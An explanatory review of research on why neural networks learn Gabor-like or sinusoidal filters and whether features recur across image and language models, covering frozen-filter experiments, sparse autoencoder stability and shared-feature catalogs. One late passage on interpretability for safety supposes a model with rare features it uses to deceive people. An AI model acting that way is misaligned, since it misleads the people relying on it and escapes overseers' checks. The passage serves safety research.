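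Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, used synthetic images to test which image statistics produce localized filters. They trained a network with 100 hidden units to distinguish images with short-range correlations between pixels from images with long-range ones. Each unit had a weight for every pixel, so the design did not confine it to one region. When the images had sharp edges, about half the units became sensitive to a small region and the rest learned wavy patterns across the whole image. When they replaced the images with Gaussian ones that had the same correlations between pairs of pixels, the localized units disappeared. Second-order statistics were therefore not enough to produce them, at least in this task.

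Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, worked out how localized weights emerge in a single unit that sets negative responses to zero. Its training objective does not explicitly require sparse or independent responses. They derived an equation for the early growth of the unit's weights, in which one term limits the weights' overall size and another determines their shape. The shape term passes the weights, smoothed over neighboring pixels, through a curve that depends on the distribution of pixel values. If the curve bends upward, a region with slightly larger weights grows faster than the others and becomes a confined peak. Otherwise, the weights become flat or wavy.

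The curve tends to bend upward when the pixel values have negative excess kurtosis, as when most pixels are nearly black or nearly white. In simulations from 30 random starts, the weights were confined when the excess kurtosis was sufficiently negative and spread out when it was positive. In 26 of 28 other runs, the equation also predicted the exact position of the peak. But non-Gaussian data does not always produce confined weights. Some strongly non-Gaussian data with elliptical distributions, in which surfaces of equal probability are ellipsoids, produced only sinusoids.

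It is not clear how well this theory applies to photographs. Lufkin and colleagues used only synthetic data, and independent component analysis found confined filters in some data with positive excess kurtosis, for which their theory predicts that a network would not learn such filters. When units became confined in Ingrosso and Goldt's experiment, the excess kurtosis of their responses fell below zero, whereas Ricci and colleagues saw it rise in networks trained on ImageNet. The synthetic images may therefore lack an important property of real ones. The theory also explains only why a filter is confined to one part of the image. The units it describes are not selective for orientation or phase, so they are not Gabor filters.

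### How the training task changes the filters

The same photographs can lead to sinusoids or to localized filters depending on the training task, so image statistics alone do not determine the filters. Torralba and Weiss (2026), in *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images*, studied networks trained without labels. Contrastive training randomly alters each image, for instance by cropping or blurring it, then adjusts the network to give similar outputs for an image and its altered copy, and different outputs for different images.

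Torralba and Weiss proved that sinusoidal filters are optimal for a simple network and a range of simple alterations. One part of their loss keeps the outputs for different images apart, and it is lowest when the outputs are white. If image statistics are the same everywhere in the image, the strengths of different frequencies are nearly independent, so a network can produce white outputs by measuring each frequency separately and dividing by its expected power. The other part of the loss keeps the outputs for altered copies of an image similar. Measuring the strength of each frequency satisfies this part too, at least when the alterations mostly shift the image, because shifts don't change that strength. If the alterations also add noise, weak frequencies become unreliable, and the best compromise is to measure mostly intermediate frequencies. Chowers and Weiss also found the peak at intermediate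 frequencies in networks trained with labels.

The networks in these experiments had 256 filters of 11×11 pixels, followed by a nonlinear step, an average over the whole image and a linear layer with 32 outputs. They were trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and six synthetic datasets of fractal noise or overlapping shapes. With simple crops, the filters became sinusoids across their full width on all nine datasets. Most other simple alterations of the images also produced sinusoids or sums of a few sinusoids. The standard strong combination of flips, crops of varying size and shape, and color changes produced much more localized filters.

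The sinusoids learned from ImageNet show that edges in the training images are not enough to produce confined filters. Torralba and Weiss suggest that confined filters are better at keeping outputs similar when images are strongly altered, but their proof does not cover that case. Their networks also average over the image right after the first layer, which discards the position of every response. A deep network keeps these positions for later layers, so we should not expect it to learn full-width sinusoids in the same situations.

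Decorrelating the red, green and blue values of natural images gives roughly one gray channel, one red–green channel and one blue–yellow channel. When Torralba and Weiss trained on color images with simple alterations, each sinusoid responded to only one of these channels. This could explain why color filters are often color-opponent, but not why color blobs lack fine stripes.

### Whether networks need the learned filters

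If image statistics and gradient descent shape the first-layer filters, a network might do equally well with other filters. Chowers and Weiss tested this by freezing the first layer of VGG networks at its random starting weights and training the rest on CIFAR-10. Accuracy hardly changed in the deeper networks. But Yosinski and colleagues had found that accuracy fell when they froze a random first layer in their AlexNet-style network on ImageNet.

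The two experiments differ in several ways:

| | VGG networks | AlexNet-style network |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | CIFAR-10, 10 categories | Half of ImageNet, 500 categories |
| First-layer filters | 64 of 3×3 pixels | 96 of 11×11 pixels |
| Color values in each patch | 27 | 363 |
| Depth | Several depths, with less loss in deeper networks | 8 layers |

The number of filters relative to the size of the patch could matter a great deal. With 64 random filters and a patch of 27 values, we can recover the patch exactly from the responses before the network discards the negative ones. With 96 filters and a patch of 363 values, we cannot recover it from one position alone, although overlapping patches make up for some of the loss. The choice of random weights may also have contributed, as Yosinski and colleagues acknowledged.

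Later experiments show that ImageNet does not require a learned first layer, which rules out the simplest explanation for Gabor-like filters. *An Empirical Study of Training Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021) reports that freezing a vision transformer's patch filters at their random initial values raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.4 to 1.7 percentage points, depending on the learning rate, because it made training more stable. At 16×16 pixels, the filters were larger than AlexNet's, but there were as many filters as color values in a patch (768), enough to preserve all the patch's information.

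*The Power of Linear Combinations* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2023) kept every spatial filter in several convolutional networks frozen at random values, not only those in the first layer. On ImageNet, most of the networks lost between 3 and 8 percentage points of accuracy, but ResNet-18 lost 35. The networks that did well have trainable 1×1 convolutions after their spatial ones, an arrangement ResNet-18 lacks. A 1×1 convolution computes weighted sums of channels at each position, so it can combine random filters into more useful ones. Greater depth, greater width and smaller first-layer filters also reduced the drop in accuracy. AlexNet has none of these advantages over the deeper VGG networks, which is consistent with the direction of both earlier results.

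Two other studies suggest that the accuracy lost by using random filters depends on how many layers have them and how they are drawn. In *Towards Understanding the Invertibility of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), networks with one convolutional layer scored 66.5% on CIFAR-10 with random filters and 68.1% with learned ones. With three layers, the scores were 74.8% and 89.3%. *Understanding the Covariance Structure of Convolutional Filters* (2022) reports that frozen filters worked better on ImageNet when their weights varied together as learned weights do, with accuracy 2% to 11% higher than with ordinary random filters. A network may therefore benefit from the overall statistics of learned filters even without the particular filters that training would produce.

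None of these experiments changed AlexNet's design one feature at a time, so they do not show which difference caused its loss of accuracy. This leaves a gap in Chowers and Weiss's argument that usefulness for classification does not explain the consistency of the first layer. Their argument is convincing for small filters in deep networks, but the clearest Gabor filters appear in networks with large first-layer filters, such as AlexNet, where the learned filters did improve accuracy.

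## Whether deeper layers agree, and what that would mean for interpretability

### The universality hypothesis

Interpretability research tries to work out how trained networks compute their outputs. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed the universality hypothesis, which holds that similar features and circuits form across different networks. A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. Olah and colleagues took it as accepted that first layers trained on natural images learn Gabor filters. They asked whether it would be surprising if later layers, assuming they also contain meaningful features, learned the same features across networks and connected them in the same ways. The premise is slightly too strong, since some networks trained on photographs, including an ordinary ResNet-34, do not learn clear Gabor filters, but the question is still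 a good one if most networks do.

Olah and colleagues drew their evidence from two kinds of feature, both of which they found in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a ResNet. Curve detectors respond to curved lines and boundaries, and come in families that cover every orientation. High-low frequency detectors respond to a fine pattern on one side and a coarse or smooth one on the other, which often occurs where an object stands in front of a blurred background. The team also saw a few low-level features recur in networks trained on Places365, a set of photographs of places.

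Olah and colleagues studied the curve detectors most closely in InceptionV1, where the units respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. The images they generated to excite one of these units as much as possible reliably contained curves. When they rotated a photograph that excited one unit, its response faded and the unit for the next orientation took over. The weights were also consistent with detecting curves. Each curve detector has positive weights for earlier detectors of similar orientation, arranged along the path of the curve, and negative weights for those of opposing orientation. When the researchers set weights by hand according to this pattern, the resulting units behaved much like the learned ones.

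The evidence that such features recur in other networks is much weaker, and Olah and colleagues called it anecdotal. They showed pictures of the detectors in four networks but did not compare the circuits behind them. They suspected that the universality hypothesis was true, but left open whether these low-level features were the exception or the rule.

Olah and colleagues also explained why high correlations between units, like those that Li and colleagues measured, do not prove that networks have learned the same feature. A detector of fur texture and a detector of dogs' bodies would respond to many of the same photographs, yet they are different features. A picture of a fur rug would distinguish them, but ordinary test photographs may include few such cases. They therefore wanted researchers to characterize a feature first and then show that that feature, not just a correlated one, forms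 in many models. To show that circuits recur, researchers would also have to find the same pattern of weights between the matching features in each model.

### Tests in the deeper layers of image networks

The explanation for the first layer does not carry over directly to later ones. Every network trained on photographs receives pixels with similar statistics, which account for much of the first layer's sensitivity to spatial frequencies. The second layer receives the responses of the filters the first layer learned, and the input to each later layer depends on more learned weights. Later layers could still agree across networks, because two first layers that carry the same information give their second layers equivalent inputs. But small differences could also build up from layer to layer, and matching scores do fall with depth.

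Deeper weights are also harder to compare. Pixels and colors come in the same order in every network, but the channels of a hidden layer do not. Suppose two networks' responses to an image x at some layer are φ(x) and φ′(x), with φ′(x) = Aφ(x), where A is a rotation or reflection. If a unit in the first network's next layer has weights w, its equivalent in the second network has weights Aw, because

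(Aw) · (Aφ(x)) = w · φ(x)

Second-layer units in two networks can do the same job with different weights. In the earlier example of stripes and plaids, if we ignore the step that discards negative values, a unit that passes on only the first stripe response, a, has weights (1, 0). Its equivalent in the plaid network has weights (1/√2, 1/√2), since (a + b)/2 + (a − b)/2 = a.

In *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, Florentin Guth and Brice Ménard corrected for this by estimating A from two networks' responses to the same images and using it to align the weights before comparing their covariances. They trained simplified VGG networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and subsets of these, with all images at 32×32 pixels. Every network had the same ten fixed spatial filters, so training changed only the weights that combine channels. Their similarity scale sets 0 at the similarity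 between a layer's covariance and a random rotation of itself, and 1 at the similarity expected between two sets of weights drawn with the same covariance.

Networks trained on different datasets were less similar in deeper layers, but changing the labels made an even bigger difference. Guth and Ménard's networks trained on true and on random labels had a similarity of only about 0.2, while two different sets of random labels led to much more similar weights. In the first layers that Chowers and Weiss compared, true and random labels led to nearly the same energy profile. The two measures are not directly comparable, and Guth and Ménard trained the random-label networks four times as long. Still, the results suggest that labels affect how a network combines channels much more than they affect the first layer's sensitivity to frequencies. If so, we can't reliably predict from the first layer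 how much later layers will agree.

Agreement is much stronger for the spatial part of the deeper weights. Guth and Ménard found that the same few spatial patterns accounted for most of the variation among filters in every layer from the second onward. The patterns looked alike across filter widths of 3, 5 and 7 pixels, and across networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. *CNN Filter DB* (2022) collects more than 1.4 billion 3×3 filters from hundreds of networks with various designs, datasets and tasks. These filters were also fairly similar across groups, with the most specialized ones in the last layers.

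The eight patterns that Babaiee and colleagues found in depthwise-separable networks are the most extreme example of agreement in deeper layers. They closely match Gaussians (smooth blobs) and their differences and derivatives. The first derivative of a Gaussian is bright on one side and dark on the other, much like a small Gabor filter for edges. Networks whose spatial filters were frozen copies of these eight exceeded 80% accuracy on ImageNet. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* gives 82.70% for ConvNeXt V2 Tiny with the eight frozen filters and 82.79% when the network learned its own. With idealized versions of the eight, the network reached 82.54%.

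Networks can share spatial filters and still learn different features. Whether a channel responds to fur or to wheels depends on the weights that combine channels, and training could adjust those weights freely even when the spatial filters were frozen. The eight-filter result is therefore strong evidence that these networks need few spatial patterns, but only weak evidence that their deeper layers detect the same things.

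### Whether the tools find the same features twice

Researchers have also tested universality in language models, which predict the next piece of text, or token. Because a single unit can respond to several unrelated things, they often look for features with a second network called a sparse autoencoder. If h is the list of numbers that a language model computes for a token at some layer, the autoencoder computes

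z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here σ sets most entries of z to zero, and training adjusts the weights W and constants b so that ĥ is close to h. Researchers treat each entry of z as a feature and label it by looking at the text that activates it. The matching column of W_dec is the direction the feature adds to the reconstruction.

If an autoencoder finds different features each time we train it, we can't assume that a mismatch between two language models' features is due to the models. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same language model and text, changing only the random seed. They paired features one to one, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least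 0.7, where 1 means identical directions.

Separate autoencoder runs shared only 42% of their features on Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30% on the much larger Llama 3 8B. With nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35% of features still appeared in only one. Some of these had clear explanations, so a single run can miss interpretable features.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, took a closer look at which features come back. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature had a close match in the other runs, using only the decoder directions. They called a feature stable if it recurred in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it recurred in at most 5%. The results depended on how the autoencoder limits the number of active features:

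| Method | Average active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the largest entries | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| Learn a threshold for each feature | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| Penalize total activity | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |

Removing stable features harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features also spanned similar subspaces from run to run, much as stripes and plaids can span the same subspace. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, but automatic labeling still produced convincing explanations. A convincing explanation therefore doesn't by itself show that a feature reflects something the language model learned.

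### Whether different language models share features

Two copies of a language model trained from different seeds can arrange similar information differently, just as image networks can. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that an autoencoder trained on one copy of a small model fails on another copy. After researchers fitted a rotation between the copies, the autoencoder explained 85% to 99% of the variance in the inner layers of the Pythia models tested. This is good evidence that the copies hold much of the same information, but weaker evidence about individual features, because any tool built for one copy will work on the other if a rotation brings their activations close enough.

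Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, provide some of the strongest evidence that models from different families share features. They trained a single autoencoder on four language models with about a billion parameters each (Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3). Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but training encourages each entry of the latent vector z to respond to the same text in all four.

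The shared autoencoder explained 80.3% of the variance on average, compared with 83.1% for autoencoders trained on each model separately. For each token, each model independently selected 128 features, of which an average of 59 were common to all four models. Ognev and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.785 between how strongly each feature responded in different models.

Part of this agreement comes from the training objective, which rewards using one model's features to reconstruct another's activations. To test the features on models that had not shaped them, Ognev and colleagues left out each of the four models in turn, trained on the other three and froze the shared features. They then fitted a new encoder and decoder for the omitted model, which together explained about 97% to 98% as much variance as an autoencoder trained separately on that model. This is a better test, but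 the fitting still trains the new encoder to select the same features as the other models' encoders.

Only 17.2% of the features had a shared label that scored at least 0.9 for clarity in one or more models. Those labels carried over well, averaging 0.85 across all four models. Models can therefore share many more features than have reliable labels.

Some models do not fit a common space well. Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, screened candidate models by fitting a linear map from each one's activations to those of Llama-3.2-3B and measuring how often the mapped activation matched the right text among 4,096 options. Every candidate scored either at least 90% or at most 5%, and they kept only the high scorers. They then trained simple classifiers on four of these models to detect properties such as toxicity and sentiment. The classifiers did about as well on a fifth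 model, scoring 0.959 against 0.966 on the original four, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This impressive result applies only to models already known to align.

Similarity scores for whole layers need careful controls as well. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that increasingly capable models converge toward a shared representation of the world. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that common scores rise with a model's width and with the number of layers searched, even without real convergence. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) explains that correcting for these effects largely removes the upward trend with model size in several scores of overall geometry, including the Procrustes distance. The trend remains in scores that measure whether models place the same items close together.

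*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters were similar mostly in the layers that process the input, and much less in the computation that leads to an answer. Untrained models were more similar than trained ones, so model design probably explains part of the agreement, as in the early convolutional layers that Kapoor and colleagues compared. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) also found partial agreement, with models sharing a small core of directions related to behavior while other directions were specific to a model or its family.

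### Which units to compare

Researchers could avoid the seed dependence of autoencoders if they could match individual neurons across models. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting positive and negative responses separately, but calls this a working hypothesis. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons give as sparse a description of a model's activity as autoencoder features do. If neurons are this easy to interpret, it is reasonable to compare them across models, though they may still differ from one model to another.

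One-to-one matching may also fail between networks of different sizes. Cammarata found that a small image network may have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger network has separate neurons for specific cars. The larger network's neurons represent the same feature in more detail, but at most one of them can be paired with the general car neuron.

What we compare matters as much as which unit we choose. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at both what activates a language model's neurons and what those neurons add to its output. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. One neuron helps the model produce "John" both in a prompt about the password cracker John the Ripper and in one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The automatic description of what activates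 this neuron doesn't mention John. Matching neurons only by the text that activates them could therefore miss a counterpart with the same effect on the output.

### What a shared catalog could and could not do

Olah and colleagues imagined that if universality held in the strongest sense, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and use it across models. If it were mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a few especially important models and hope that these stopped changing every year. If it held only in part, some findings would carry over between models and others would have to be learned from scratch.

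A shared catalog could save researchers a lot of work by letting them attach a new model to it and reuse the existing labels. They now usually train new autoencoders for every language model and label the features again, and a single collection of autoencoders can contain millions of features.

The evidence from language models fits the intermediate case best, so researchers should treat each reused label as a hypothesis. They can test it by checking whether the feature responds to the expected text in the new model, then strengthening or removing the feature to see whether the output changes as expected. Features that recur across autoencoder seeds are a sensible place to start, since they also tend to matter more to the model's predictions.

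Even a good shared catalog could omit features that only one model has, because training an autoencoder on several models favors features that help reconstruct all of them. High average explained variance would not rule out such omissions, since a rarely active feature contributes little to the average. This could be a serious problem for safety research, because the missing features might include ones that a model uses to deceive people in rare situations. Researchers would still need to search each important model for features unique to it, for example by studying the activations that the shared features reconstruct poorly.

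A catalog of features also does not explain how a model uses them. Two models could both represent that a customer is angry, but one might use this to apologize and the other to end the conversation. Ognev and colleagues scored how well each shared feature tracked its input and how strongly it affected the output, then compared the scores between models. The average correlations were only 0.52 for input and 0.48 for output. When they strengthened the same feature in different models, the outputs shifted toward the same concept, but features that detected particular tokens never had this effect.

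Curve detectors in InceptionV1 feed into later features that detect circles and three-dimensional curvature. If another network also has curve detectors, researchers would have to trace the weights leading out of them to learn whether they have the same role there.
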